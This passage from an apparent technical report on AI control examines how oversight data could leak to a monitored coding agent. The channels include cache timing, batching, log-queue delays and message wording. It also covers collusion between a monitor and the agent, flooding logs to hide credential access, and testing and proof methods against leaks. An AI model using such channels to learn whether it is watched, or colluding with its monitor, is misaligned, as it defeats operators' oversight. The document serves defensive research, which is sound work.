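Before a model can continue a text, its server has to process the whole text. Many servers save the results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same words, so the reply starts sooner. If the monitor and the agent's side share this cache, the agent's side can learn from a fast reply that the monitor recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Some services also report how much of a prompt came from the cache, so the agent's side doesn't need to time the reply.

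The monitor's instructions are the text most at risk, because they open every prompt the monitor model receives. The coding agent's own prompts begin with the operator's instructions, so it can't easily test other openings through the harness, but it could if someone left a key to the model service in the container. The company should keep such keys out of the container and ask its provider to separate the caches of different accounts. It can also start each monitor prompt with a secret random string, so that no outside prompt matches. Changing the string once a day preserves most of the time that caching saves. Only separate caches, however, stop the monitor's prompts from pushing the agent's entries out of a full cache.

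Servers also process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the text a model writes. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may group its additions differently for a larger batch. The difference usually has no visible effect, but if two possible next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, even when the model always picks the most likely word. The rest of the text may then diverge.

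The agent's behaviour can therefore depend on how many monitor requests share its batch. An agent would struggle to learn anything from this, because it doesn't know what it would otherwise have written. The problem mainly affects the guarantee, because exact noninterference fails even though no oversight text has reached the agent. The company can give the monitor its own server, or use software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, though such software may be slower.

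### A full log queue

The company's policy forbids the collector from sending receipts to the harness. An engineer who wants complete records might add receipts anyway, so that the harness waits before each tool call until the queue has room for the record. Suppose the agent makes one tool call per second and observes a short delay, or a long one when the queue is full.

If the agent can always tell the two delays apart, each call carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the channel carries at most 1 bit per second. Now suppose other work on the machine makes 10% of short delays look long and 10% of long delays look short. The capacity of this kind of channel, with error rate p, is

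C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures the uncertainty that the errors add. For p = 0.1 it is about 0.47, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits per second. At that rate, a cooperating monitor could send roughly 1,900 bits in an hour, or a seven-bit score in about 13 seconds.

These figures assume only two delays. Four distinguishable delays would carry up to 2 bits per call. Kemmerer calculated the effect of using more delays for two programs sharing a processor, where switching between programs took one millisecond and the clock was accurate to a microsecond. Sending one bit per switch gave 998 bits per second, while sending eight gave 6,369. Above eight bits per switch, the rate fell because the delays took too long. A coarser clock in the container would reduce the number of delays the agent could distinguish.

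An accidental leak through the same queue would carry much less. The right measure is mutual information, the average amount that one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Let X be whether the monitor model flagged an action, and Y whether the next delay was long. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is what remains for someone who knows X. Suppose the monitor flags 2% of actions, and that the queue is full after 30% of flagged actions and 5% of others. Then

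I(X; Y) ≈ 0.307 − 0.298 = 0.009 bits per action.

If the actions are independent, 1,000 of them leak about 9 bits. Capacity is the largest mutual information a sender can achieve by choosing its signals. This queue's capacity is about 0.086 bits per action, nearly ten times the accidental leak. An agent working alone could approach that rate by attempting borderline actions, but it would learn only how the monitor judged them. A cooperating monitor could use the same delays to pass the agent a reviewer's note.

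### Complete records without the delay

| Remedy | Effect on the channel | Effect on the records |
|---|---|---|
| Reply after a fixed time | Closes it as long as the collector always meets the deadline | Complete until the collector misses a deadline |
| Larger queue | Makes long delays rarer but leaves the channel open | Complete |
| Drop records when the queue is full | Removes the delay | Incomplete |
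| Separate hardware | Stops competition for processor and disk, but not the wait for a receipt | No effect |

Dropping records is the worst of these for oversight. An agent could flood the queue with harmless commands and then open the credentials file while the collector was discarding entries. The fixed reply time is better, but when the collector misses its deadline, the company still has to drop the record, delay the agent or end the run.

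The company can make that moment very unlikely by reserving enough storage before the run begins. If a run may have at most 1,000 actions, and the harness caps the record of each at 10 megabytes, the log machine needs 10 gigabytes. The collector writes every record there immediately, and the monitor model reads the stored copy at its own pace. The space can't run out, however slowly the monitor works. If the reply time is also fixed, the delay no longer depends on the score. If the log machine fails anyway, ending the run is the safest choice, and the company can count it among the permitted stops.

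Score-based blocking has the same timing problem, because the harness can't run an action until the monitor model has scored it. The harness should release every decision after the same interval, for example three seconds, and apply one fixed outcome if no score has arrived by then. Delaying every harmless command by three seconds is a serious drawback, which is another reason to base blocks on public rules that a simple program can check.

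### The Pump and one-way links

Designers of military networks faced this trade-off long before AI agents existed. A less secret network, Low, often has to send data to a more secret one, High. Kang and Moskowitz observed in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* that the transfer is unreliable unless High acknowledges the data, but that these acknowledgements may make it insecure because High can send information back to Low by varying when each one arrives.

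*Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) describes the Naval Research Laboratory's Pump, a device that sits between the two networks, Low and High. When Low sends a message, the Pump saves it in a buffer that survives a power failure. The Pump then acknowledges the message itself, after a random delay based on a moving average of how quickly High has been accepting messages. It forwards the message to High separately. The average keeps Low from sending much faster than High can receive, while the randomness and the buffer hide the timing of any single acknowledgement.

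In the company's system, the harness and container would be Low and the log machine High. The Pump narrows the timing channel without closing it, because the average delay in its acknowledgements to Low still depends on High. It also closes Low's connection when High fails, which reveals the failure to Low. Kang and colleagues had analysed the Pump only in normal operation and had not yet studied errors and recovery. They also warned that an implementation might reveal how many connections were active.

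In *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues write that the Pump's leakage is also hard to calculate. The leakage limit of their Quantized Pump follows directly from its design. The high side may send the low side exactly one bit every T seconds, which raises or lowers the low side's sending rate by a fixed step R. The channel can therefore carry at most 1/T bits per second, even if the two sides cooperate.

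A slower return channel needs a larger buffer. If High stops accepting data while Low is sending at its maximum rate L, the rate falls by only one step every T seconds, and the buffer has to hold everything that arrives in the meantime:

T(L + (L − R) + … + R) = ½ T L (L/R + 1).

With T = 600 seconds, a maximum rate of 1 megabyte per second and steps of 0.1, the buffer needs 3.3 gigabytes and the channel carries at most six bits per hour. Another version, which drops the rate straight to zero whenever High falls behind, needs only 0.6 gigabytes. In general, though, it reaches 45% of an ordinary buffer's throughput, while the first version matches that throughput. Since storage is cheap, the company would do better with the larger buffer.

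A one-way link removes the return channel. A data diode, for example, can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Some governments require such devices between networks with different secrecy levels. New Zealand's GCSB (2025) calls for a high-assurance diode between confidential and unclassified networks, but accepts lower assurance where the more secret network is classified only as restricted.

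The sender on a one-way link gets no notice when a record is lost, so it can send each record twice. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of loss, both copies would be lost for about one record in a million. Real losses often come in bursts, so the copies should be sent some time apart. The sender can also number the records so that the receiver can detect a gap, though the receiver can't request the missing record.

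A diode protects only the cable it is installed on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) advises that installing one is not enough to provide security between networks. Traffic through a shared model server would bypass it completely. The stop control would also need a separate path back to the harness. A diode therefore suits a company that watches a run and occasionally ends it, but a monitor that must approve each action needs a return signal every time.

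### Measuring the remaining leakage

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) measures the residual capacity of covert channels in an agent's outgoing messages, meaning how much hidden data each channel still carries after a defence has acted. For each kind of channel, one program hides random bits in a harmless message, the message passes through the defence, and a second program tries to recover the bits. Metere then calculates the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits.

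A common shortcut estimates leakage as 1 − H(a), where a is the receiver's accuracy. In a finite test, chance can make this estimate positive for a closed channel, where the true value is zero. For example, a receiver that guesses at random might be right 48% of the time, which gives about 0.001 bits. Metere estimates mutual information directly and subtracts a standard correction for this bias.

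Accuracy is far more misleading when the secret usually has the same value. If the monitor flags 2% of actions, an agent that always guesses "not flagged" is right 98% of the time. The shortcut would give 0.86 bits per action, even though the agent has learned nothing. A test of accuracy alone can also miss a real leak. In the log-queue example, a long delay raises the chance that an action was flagged from 2% to 11%, but the best guess is still "not flagged", so accuracy stays at 98%.

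Small samples also hide weak leaks. With 80 observations of that queue, Metere's correction would be 0.009 bits, as large as the leak itself.

In Metere's timing tests, rounding the sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the channel open, while sending every message at a fixed pace reduced the measured information to zero. That supports releasing monitor decisions at fixed times, although the tests covered outgoing messages and used 20 trials for each text or timing channel. The zero result also applies only to the programs that tried to use the channel. Mutual information measured from one decoder's output can't exceed what the original observations contain, so a better decoder might recover more. To test oversight data this way, the company would vary the monitor's findings and measure what the container can recover.

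Some covert channels remain even in designs that aim to control everything an agent can do. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system in which agents request whole tasks, such as fetching a document, instead of opening files or network connections. They list four remaining channels: the timing of requests, the size of outputs, whether the agent makes a request at all, and its choice among acceptable wordings. They would release requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to fixed sizes, require templates and limit rates. They state that covert channels "cannot be completely eliminated" and aim to make them slow and easy to monitor. The paper has no measurements, so it doesn't show how slow the channels would become.

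The company can apply the same measures to everything that returns from the oversight side, but it shouldn't copy the AgenticOS design unchanged. AgenticOS gives agents one function that reports the time and another that reports their remaining resource budget. The time function supplies the clock that a timing channel needs, and the budget function could become a channel if the monitor drew on the same budget.

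### When a few bits are enough

Limiting capacity makes sense only if fewer bits mean less harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this need not hold when both ends of the channel are strategic, meaning that they can reason about what to send and how the other end will interpret it. An ordinary faulty program doesn't pick out the most damaging part of a customer's file to leak, but a strategic one could send only whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The two ends may not need to agree on a code in advance if they share enough knowledge to recognise which fact matters.

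The ten-minute Quantized Pump effectively limits leaks of the monitor's instructions but does little to keep its verdict from the coding agent. A cooperating monitor could use a single bit to tell the agent, within ten minutes, whether anyone had noticed it opening the credentials file. Sending the full text of the instructions, 12,000 characters that compress to about two bits each, would take more than five months.

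Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which is enough to restore the link between a limit on bits and a limit on harm:

- the sender is not strategic;
- the two ends lack the shared knowledge they would need to single out a harmful fact;
- the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is the uncertainty about it in bits.

The first condition is the most practical for the company. A simple program with a fixed workload can control every resource the agent also uses, so the monitor model can't affect the timing. This is another use of Lampson's masking. A language model can't easily meet the condition itself, because nobody can list and check everything a trained model might do.

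The second condition is hard to establish. Two copies of one model share almost all their knowledge, so the company should at least use a different model as the monitor. But models from different developers have also learned from much of the same public text, and no test can rule out that both would recognise the same important fact.

The third condition is strict. If the agent expects 2% of its actions to raise an alert, the entropy of one verdict is only 0.141 bits, and the first bit through the pump exceeds that. The limit must also cover the whole period in which the verdict is useful. Keeping the leak below the entropy prevents the agent from always learning the verdict with certainty, but a partial leak can still change the agent's estimate of the odds enough to affect its next action.

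Schroeder de Witt's paper is a conceptual note without experiments, so it doesn't show how often current models could coordinate in this way. Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers may have to limit harm directly where they can't guarantee confinement. That argument holds however often models coordinate, and it applies to permitted blocks and stops as well as to covert channels. The company could, for example, give the agent credentials that work only on a test server, so that the agent would gain very little from knowing that nobody was watching.

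## What testing a running system can show

The assembled system may leak even if the company has followed its policy throughout, with alerts on another machine, the same message for every block, and a log queue that no longer delays the agent. An engineer may have left a debugging message in the harness or connected a dashboard to the wrong search index. A tester can't tell from a single run what the agent would have received after a different score, so they have to compare runs.

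### Paired runs, step by step

The tester makes two runs that differ only in their oversight data and looks for any difference in what reaches the agent:

1. List every point where data enter the agent's side, including prompts, command output, new files in the container and replies from the network. Record the raw bytes and the arrival time at each point.
2. Replace the agent's model with a small program that replays a fixed list of outputs. The list can come from an earlier run, or the tester can write it.
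3. Restore the same snapshot of the whole system before each run, and fix the clock and random seeds where possible.
4. Run the list twice with identical oversight data. Any difference is noise, such as a process number or the name of a temporary file. Remove its cause if possible, since a tester who ignores a noisy field will also ignore a leak in it.
5. Change only the oversight data and run the list again.
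6. Compare each delivery in order. Stop at the first difference in bytes, and compare arrival times separately over many pairs.
7. Add a deliberate leak and check that the test reports it.

In step 5, the tester should vary scores, thresholds, notes and the number of open alerts. Each pair of values should lead to the same permitted decisions, as scores of 15 and 66 do. When the tester compares bytes, a program that returns chosen scores can replace the monitor model. The timing comparison needs the real monitor, because the replacement uses too little processor time to slow anything down.

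Here is what one pair might look like.

| Delivery to the agent | Score of 15 | Score of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the test suite | 2,114 bytes after 8.31 s | The same bytes after 8.29 s |
| Contents of the credentials file | 312 bytes after 0.04 s | The same bytes after 0.05 s |
| Error for a missing file | {"error": "not found", "retry": false} | {"retry": false, "error": "not found"} |

The two errors mean the same thing, but their fields are in a different order, perhaps because the harness fills them in as other programs respond. An agent could learn something about its score from that order. Metere lists field order, invisible characters and extra spaces among the places where a harmless-looking message can hide data. The tester should therefore compare the raw bytes rather than the displayed text.

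### Why compare inputs and not behaviour

A tester could give a live agent the same task under high and low monitor scores and compare its behavior. This is weaker evidence than comparing its inputs, because an agent may receive a score without reacting to it, and a later model might react. If the inputs match, no model can respond to the score, unless the agent and monitor share a model server whose arithmetic changes with the monitor's load.

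Comparing behaviour also takes far more runs. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, starts from the problem that there is often no single correct output, only a distribution of acceptable behaviours. Suppose the agent opens the credentials file in 20% of runs after a low score and 25% after a high one. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The standard approximation gives

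7.849 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 runs in each group,

where the factor 7.849 comes from the chosen 80% and 5%. A single replayed pair would expose a score printed in an error message, and replaying it costs nothing in calls to the agent's model.

### Markers planted in alerts

Paired runs need a system that the tester can reset. On a live system, the company can plant a marker, a string that appears nowhere else, in every alert, note and rule file, then search everything delivered to the agent for the marker. If each store has its own marker, a match also shows which store the text came from.

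Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, planted marker strings in text that agents would read, then searched for them in logs of the agents' model inputs. They wanted to trace harmful agents to the accounts running them, but the company can search its own logs in the same way. The search recovered every reference code they put into a conversation. Markers on web pages were sometimes lost before reaching the agent's model, though when a language model extracted the page's content first, the reported markers still got through more than 60% of the time. In another test, with filtering programs between the markers and the agent, markers in file names and visible text survived better than those in metadata. The company should therefore put its marker in the alert's title and body, and make it look like an ordinary reference code so that a leaked marker doesn't reveal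 the test.

A search should tolerate small changes. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark with a marker for detecting whether models have trained on it, first looks for an exact match, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. It then slides a window along the text and computes

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer string).

For the 15-character marker "QX7-MAPLE-20419", one wrong character gives a similarity of about 0.93.

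Rewording is a much bigger problem. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how private data spread between cooperating agents. On 1,000 test passages, an exact search for markers raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the leaks. A language model acting as judge found 92.6% of them and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the harmless passages. Many of the benchmark's secrets were ordinary facts without markers, so an exact search would probably do better if every alert carried one. But 82% of the leaks the full system detected were leaks of meaning, such as paraphrases, which rarely preserve a random code.

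Markers with meaning survive rewording better. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests methods for keeping examples in a prompt private, uses random characters, rare words and false facts, such as the sun rising in the west. An alert could likewise mention an office that the company doesn't have, and a summary might repeat that detail. Chocron and colleagues planted five features of topic and tone in each conversation and counted a match when their detector found at least three. The detector matched 96.4% of marked conversations, and 83.1% after a model had reworded them. It also matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations.

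No marker can follow information that has stopped being text:

| How the finding reaches the agent | Search for an exact marker | Paired comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A search result copies the alert | Finds it | Finds it |
| A program encodes or compresses the alert | Misses it unless the search decodes the data | Finds it |
| An assistant summarises the alert | Usually misses it | Finds it if the summary changes |
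| An error shows the number of open alerts | Misses it | Finds it if the number differs between runs |
| A reply comes later after a high score | Misses it | Needs many timing measurements |

The company should also leak something deliberately to check that the search detects it. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested Vigil and Rebuff, two tools that plant a marker word in an application's instructions and look for it in the model's answers. With default settings, neither tool detected any of the study's prompt leaks.

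### Random tests of noninterference

Replaying a list of commands exposes only the bugs that those commands reach. If no command asks for a missing file, for example, the replay won't reveal a bug that puts the score in the "not found" error. Random testing generates many lists automatically.

In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014), Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues used this method while designing a small abstract machine that labels every number as secret or public. They used QuickCheck, which generates random test cases, to search for programs that made the machine leak. Two programs generated separately would almost never have the same public parts, so the researchers generated one program and made the second by changing only its secret numbers.

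In one early design, a program could store a public number at a secret address. Suppose the memory starts as 0, 0 and the program stores a 1:

| Secret address | Memory afterwards | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | Both public |
| 1 | 0, 1 | Both public |

The program never copies the secret, but the position of the 1 reveals it, just as the choice between high.txt and low.txt revealed the score in the Tether example.

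Hriţcu and colleagues measured how well the testing worked by planting known bugs one at a time and timing the search for each. Uniformly random programs ran for an average of 0.47 instructions, usually because they crashed at once, and found only four of the six bugs within five minutes. A better generator, which ran each program while writing it and added only instructions that would not crash it, found all six. It cut the average time to find one bug, a rule that labelled the sum of a secret and a public number as public, from 83 seconds to less than a millisecond.

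The choice of what to compare made a similar difference. These are the results for a larger version of the machine, with jumps and procedure calls:

| What the test compares | Average time to find a bug |
|---|---|
| Memory at the end of the run | Missed one bug within five minutes |
| The whole visible state at the end | 6.8 s |
| The same, from more varied starting states | 1.5 s |
| The visible state at every public step | 0.22 s |
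| One step at a time, from small arbitrary states | 0.002 s |

Single steps are fast to test, but the tester needs a precise rule for which intermediate states should look alike, and finding that rule is much of the work of a security proof. Tests that start from arbitrary states can also produce failures that no real run could reach.

The most useful lesson for the company is to compare every delivery to the agent, not just the end of the run. The company's test generator should mix ordinary tool calls with missing files, oversized outputs, timeouts and parallel calls. Some runs should start with a full alert store or a collector that has just restarted. The generator should also choose pairs of scores that lead to the same decisions, or the tester will have to discard many runs.

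When a test fails, QuickCheck deletes and simplifies parts of the test case as long as the case still fails. For one of the planted bugs, this typically reduced a program of 20 to 40 instructions to four. The company could reduce a failing run of 200 tool calls to a single request for a missing file, provided it removes the same calls from both runs.

Tests of a real harness will run more slowly. The abstract machine was deterministic and ran thousands of tests per second, whereas resetting a container may take several seconds. Random testing also depends on the generator being correct. When Hriţcu and colleagues later proved that a more realistic machine was secure, they found a serious flaw in their definition of which states look alike. Testing had missed the flaw because the generator had an error. A tester should therefore count how many runs actually included a timeout, a full queue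 or a missing file.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose that a fraction p of all run pairs would show a difference. The chance that n independent pairs show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 pairs without a difference, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 0.03% per run, which still allows about 300 leaks in a million runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million pairs.

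The pairs have to be independent. Ten runs with 1,000 tool calls each do not count as 10,000 runs, because all the calls in a run share the same starting state and settings.

Timing needs a different calculation, because arrival times vary even when nothing leaks. Suppose replies have a standard deviation of 5 ms, and a high score delays them by 0.1 ms on average. For the same 80% and 5% as before, the tester needs

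2 × 7.849 × (5 / 0.1)² ≈ 39,200 measurements in each group.

Replay can reduce this number. If the times within a pair have a correlation of 0.9, about 3,900 pairs are enough. Random delays that double the standard deviation to 10 ms raise the requirement to about 157,000 per group, so they make the leak harder for both the tester and the agent to detect.

An agent can benefit from a difference in delay that is too small for a modest test to detect. Suppose the delays follow a bell curve, and the agent knows the average delay for each of two equally likely findings. Suppose also that it can guess the finding correctly 50.4% of the time from one reply. If the finding stays the same for 1,000 replies, the agent can guess correctly about 62% of the time. A tester with 1,000 measurements per group would detect the difference only about 7% of the time.

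A test that compares only averages can also miss a large leak. If replies always take 10 ms after a low score, and either 5 or 15 ms with equal probability after a high one, the averages are identical, but the timing of every reply reveals the score. The tester should compare the whole distributions.

Neither calculation covers conditions outside the test. The 0.03% applies to the mix of tasks, scores and machine loads that the tester sampled, and the timing result applies to the load during the test. An agent that adapts can deliberately create conditions that the tester didn't sample. Suppose a leak appears only after a command that occurs in one of every 100,000 ordinary runs. A test of 10,000 pairs would miss it about 90% of the time, but an agent that discovered the command could use it in every run.

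### What watching the messages can't settle

Watching the traffic is easier than doing paired runs, but it is usually not enough to show that the messages reaching the agent carry nothing extra. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* that this is so even when the messages have exactly the expected mix.

They consider an agent that holds private records and sends messages to an outside agent. A passive auditor sees every message and knows the correct distribution exactly, but doesn't know which private fact each message was based on. The same mathematics applies when the oversight side is the sender, its findings are the private facts and the coding agent is the receiver.

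Suppose the harness ends each reply with "done" or "finished" and is designed to choose between them by coin toss. In a faulty version, it writes "done" exactly when the monitor has flagged the action. For simplicity, suppose the monitor flags half of all actions.

| Version | Flagged, "done" | Flagged, "finished" | Not flagged, "done" | Not flagged, "finished" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
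| Faulty | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In both versions, half the replies end in "done". An auditor who sees only the replies can't tell the versions apart, however many replies there are. Yet the faulty version reveals one bit about the findings per reply, while the coin-toss version reveals nothing about them.

In general, let μ be the distribution of the findings and β the distribution of the messages. The leakage in one message, measured as mutual information, can be anything in the range

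0 ≤ I ≤ G(μ, β),

where G is the largest mutual information that any pairing of findings with messages could have without changing μ or β. In the example, G is 1 bit. If the harness were designed to write "done" two-thirds of the time, G would be 0.459 bits. G is zero only when there is just one possible finding or just one possible message.

The same problem remains when Pandey and colleagues also let the auditor check the distribution of messages separately for each task. The auditor can be certain of the total leakage only if, within every task, the message or the remaining private information has just one possible value.

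One experiment demonstrated the problem using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that read invented incident reports and wrote messages assigning each to one of 16 destinations. A leaking sender revealed a private bit in all 8,192 test rounds. It chose the right destination 98.60% of the time, compared with 98.90% for an honest sender. Monitors that checked for odd structure or unlikely wording did no better than chance. A monitor built with knowledge of how the sender worked could usually detect it from groups of 16 messages, but performed close to chance against another sender that followed the expected distribution more closely.

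The company can do better than this auditor because it has the findings. In the "done" example, one reply and its finding let a tester identify the version correctly 75% of the time. Ten matches in a row would happen by coin toss only once in 1,024 attempts. The company should therefore compare messages with scores rather than check the messages alone. This comparison can still fail if the monitor and the agent share a secret key, because the encoded messages can look unrelated to the findings.

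### A bound from restricting the messages

Pandey and colleagues also tested a restricted interface. A trusted program read each message, extracted the destination and passed on only a fixed string for that destination, or "reject" if it found none. This left 17 possible messages. The receiver's decisions stayed exactly the same, but the program that had been recovering the private bit went from 100% success to 49.95%, no better than guessing.

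Seventeen messages could carry up to log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, but nearly all of that goes to stating the destination. When the destination is correct, it determines the whole message and leaves no room for the private bit, so only mistakes can carry it. If a fraction ε of messages are mistaken, and the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every destination, the leakage is at most 2ε. The leaking sender made 115 mistakes in 8,192 rounds, which gives

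2 × 115 / 8,192 ≈ 0.028 bits per message.

Any sender behind the trusted program, even one that shares a key with the receiver, is subject to this bound and can leak more only by making more mistakes.

For the company, the trusted program would sit between the oversight side and the harness and send only "continue", "blocked" or "stopped". If a public rule about commands fully determines which message the agent gets, the content reveals nothing about the findings. Suppose instead that the monitor model can override the rule in 1% of messages. For findings of any kind, the general bound with K possible messages is

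H(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1),

where H(ε) is the uncertainty about whether an override occurred. With ε = 0.01 and K = 3, this is about 0.091 bits per message, or up to 91 bits over 1,000 messages. The bound covers neither the timing of messages nor a reviewer's free-text comments.

### Interpreting failures and passes

| Test | What a failure establishes | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of bytes | The tested setup breaks the guarantee, if identical oversight data give identical bytes | The replayed outputs revealed no difference between the findings tried |
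| Comparison of times | The delay probably depends on the findings | Any average delay is probably smaller than the test was designed to detect |
| Search for markers | Text from a particular store reached the agent | No recognisable copy passed the points searched |
| Random testing | A specific list of commands causes a leak | The generator found no leak of the kinds it can reach |
| Match with expected messages | The system differs from its design, whether or not it leaks | Almost nothing about leakage, unless only one message is possible |
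| Check of a restricted interface | Some data bypass the trusted program | The content of that channel stays within the calculated bound, if the program is correct |

One confirmed difference in bytes is enough to reject the claim, and later passes don't restore it until someone fixes the cause. Each apparent timing leak needs a second test on fresh measurements, because about ten of every 200 timing comparisons at the 5% level will look significant by chance.

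A marker in the agent's context counts as a failure even if the agent does nothing with it.

If a test misses a leak planted to check it, a pass from that test is no evidence that the system is free of leaks. If the test catches the planted leak, a pass still applies only to the version tested, because an update to the harness, the monitor or the model server can open a new route for leaks. The company should therefore store the replay lists and run them again after every change.

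## What formal verification can prove

A tester can try only some scores and some lists of commands. A formal proof can cover all of them at once, because it reasons about the rules that produce the outputs instead of sampling the outputs. But a proof concerns a mathematical description of a system, and its value for the real system depends on four questions:

- What does the description include? Many leave out time, so a proof about them can't rule out leaks through delays.
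- What property does the proof establish?
- What does it assume about everything else?
- What connects the description to the program that actually runs?

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues point out in *seL4* that attackers have broken many systems with published security proofs. Sometimes the proof contained an error, sometimes an assumption was unrealistic, and sometimes the proved property was weaker than people thought. Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean nearly eliminate proof errors, because they accept a proof only if every step passes a small checking program. People still have to judge whether the assumptions are realistic and whether the property is strong enough.

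A proof about a description of a system may not hold for the running code. INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial operating system, has a machine-checked proof of isolation, but the proof covers a hand-written description that engineers matched to the code by careful informal argument. A programming mistake could therefore break the isolation without invalidating the proof. Tether's proofs have a similar gap because they start from abstract actions, not system calls.

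### A proof for the small harness

The usual way to prove noninterference is unwinding, which replaces a claim about whole runs with a few claims about single steps. The harness that leaked scores in its error messages is small enough to show how this works. It accepts read(file) from the agent and score(n) from the monitor, and after the second repair it returns only "not found" for a missing file.

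The harness's state has two parts, the files F and the last score n. Two states look alike to the agent, written s ~ t, if they hold the same files. The proof needs three facts:

1. **Same output.** If s ~ t, the agent's next read returns the same text in both states.
2. **Same step.** If s ~ t and the agent issues the same command in both, the new states still look alike.
3. **Invisible step.** If the monitor sends a score in state s, the new state looks like s.

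All three hold. A read returns either a file's contents or "not found", and both depend only on F. A read also changes nothing, and score(n) changes only n.

Now take any sequence of commands and run it beside the purged sequence, which leaves out the scores. Here is the short history from before:

| Command | Full run | Purged run | Why the states look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | F, no score | F, no score | They are identical |
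| read(credentials) | F, no score | F, no score | Same step |
| score(82) | F, 82 | F, no score | Invisible step |
| read(notes.txt) | "not found" | "not found" | Same step; the texts match by "same output" |

The argument works for a history of any length because each new command preserves the resemblance between the full and purged runs. The agent's outputs therefore match in both, which is Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference.

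The original harness fails the first condition because it returns different errors for two states that look alike to the agent, with the same files but scores of 82 and 15. The second condition catches leaks that appear later. Suppose the harness returns a plain "not found" but also saves a file called debug-82.txt. The output the agent receives now reveals nothing, but the two states no longer hold the same files, and a later read could reveal the difference.

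However, the description does not include timing, so a harness that waited one second per point of the score before returning "not found" would pass all three conditions.

### LLMbda

Proving things about a real harness is much harder, because a language model's replies are random and may contain code that the harness then runs. Garby and colleagues developed LLMbda, a calculus (a small programming language) for writing such harnesses, with security proofs in Lean. Its theorems cover every program in the language, unlike the theorem for FIDES.

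Every value in LLMbda has a label. In the simplest version, a label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret, so a secret score of 82 is written ["S"]:82, and public, trusted data have the empty label []. The current conversation with the model also has a label, which combines the labels of everything the program has sent. The program-counter label covers the data that determined whether the program would reach its current step.

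| Operation | Effect | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| send | Adds a prompt to the conversation | Allowed only if the program-counter label may flow to the conversation's label, which then joins the prompt's label |
| recv | Gets a reply from the model and runs it as code | The code runs with the conversation's label as its program-counter label |
| fork | Works in a copy of the conversation, then restores the original | The answer keeps its label |
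| clear | Empties the conversation | The empty conversation takes the program-counter label |

The rule for recv lets the harness run unchecked code. If the conversation contains untrusted text, everything the model's code computes is untrusted too, whatever the code does. The proofs make no assumption about how the interpreter translates a reply into code, so a strange reply keeps its label even if the interpreter mistranslates it.

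Fork and clear replace the separate isolated models that FIDES and CaMeL use. A programmer can get the same isolation by writing a function of a few lines that forks the conversation, clears the copy, asks the question in the cleared copy and returns the answer.

### The main theorem

LLMbda treats the model as a source of random replies with unknown probabilities. The probability of each reply can depend on the conversation so far, and the theorem holds whatever these probabilities are. A program then has a probability for each possible final result. If the probabilities of these results add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the program never finishes.

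For example, suppose a model that follows instructions perfectly flips a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. A program that samples two flips in separate forks and counts the heads returns 0 with probability 0.49, 1 with probability 0.42 and 2 with probability 0.09.

The main theorem is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Choose an observer who may see data up to label m, and two starting points that differ only in data this observer may not see. Let μ₀ and μ₁ give the probability of each final observation q from the two starting points. The theorem guarantees a single ω, with total probability at most 1, such that

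μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q.

In other words, the two sets of results could become identical if some of the unfinished runs finished. The table shows one pair of scores that satisfies the theorem and one that violates it:

| What the observer sees | Score 15 | Score 82, allowed | Score 82, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "done" | 60% | 59% | 30% |
| "retry" | 38% | 37% | 66% |
| Nothing, because the run never finishes | 2% | 4% | 4% |

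The smallest possible ω uses the larger probability in each row of finished results. These probabilities add up to 60% + 38% = 98% in the allowed case, which is within 100%, but 60% + 66% = 126% in the forbidden case, so no ω exists there.

A run that breaks a label rule gets stuck, and the theorem treats it as unfinished. The theorem therefore permits a program whose label checks stop 40% of runs after a high score and none after a low one. An outer script that detects the stop and retries can leak more information, as CaMeL's retry loop did. Garby and colleagues avoid this by writing the retry loop in LLMbda, so that the label rules apply to the loop too.

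Their proof doesn't compare the two runs directly. It introduces a second set of rules that skips a computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer may see, and returns an empty value instead. There are 76 of these rules, and the proof establishes three facts about them:

- Skipping never makes a visible result less likely, so the skipping version's probabilities are at least as large as those of the real program.
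- The skipping version gives the same probabilities from both starting points, because it doesn't use the hidden data.
- Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

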